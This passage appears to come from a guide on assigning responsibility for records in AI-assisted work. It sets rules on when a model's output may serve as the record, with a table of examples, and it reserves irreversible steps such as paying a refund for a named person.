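4. *Name who decides when no check exists.* Osmani gives the reason for choosing a person, which is that agents don't bear the consequences. But he also cites a Wharton study in which nearly three quarters of people accepted an AI's answer when it was wrong, so that person needs the original evidence as well as the model's account.

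If a check exists and costs less than the errors it would prevent, the model shouldn't hold the record. If the check costs more, the model can hold the record while staff check a sample. If no check exists, the model can hold a labelled record for reversible steps, but the named person has to decide before any irreversible step.

| Record | Writer | Check that could overturn it | Who decides without a check |
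|---|---|---|---|
| Amount refunded on order 4471 | The provider's code | The customer's bank statement | An employee, together with the provider |
| Items the customer wants to return | The intake model | The customer's reply | The manager, before payment |
| A quotation in the review | The model | An exact search of the saved study | The owner, if the saved copy is unreadable |
| What the 40 studies show together | The model | None | The owner, before changing the policy |
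| Whether customers can log in | The test program | A login attempt on the live site | The engineer who releases the change |
| Why the agent chose a design | The model | None, unless the code contradicts it | The engineer who next changes that code |

The intake model's reading of the email can serve as the record while an agent looks up the order and drafts a reply, since a mistake at that stage only means correcting the draft. Before the shop pays $245, the manager has to read the email or ask the customer.
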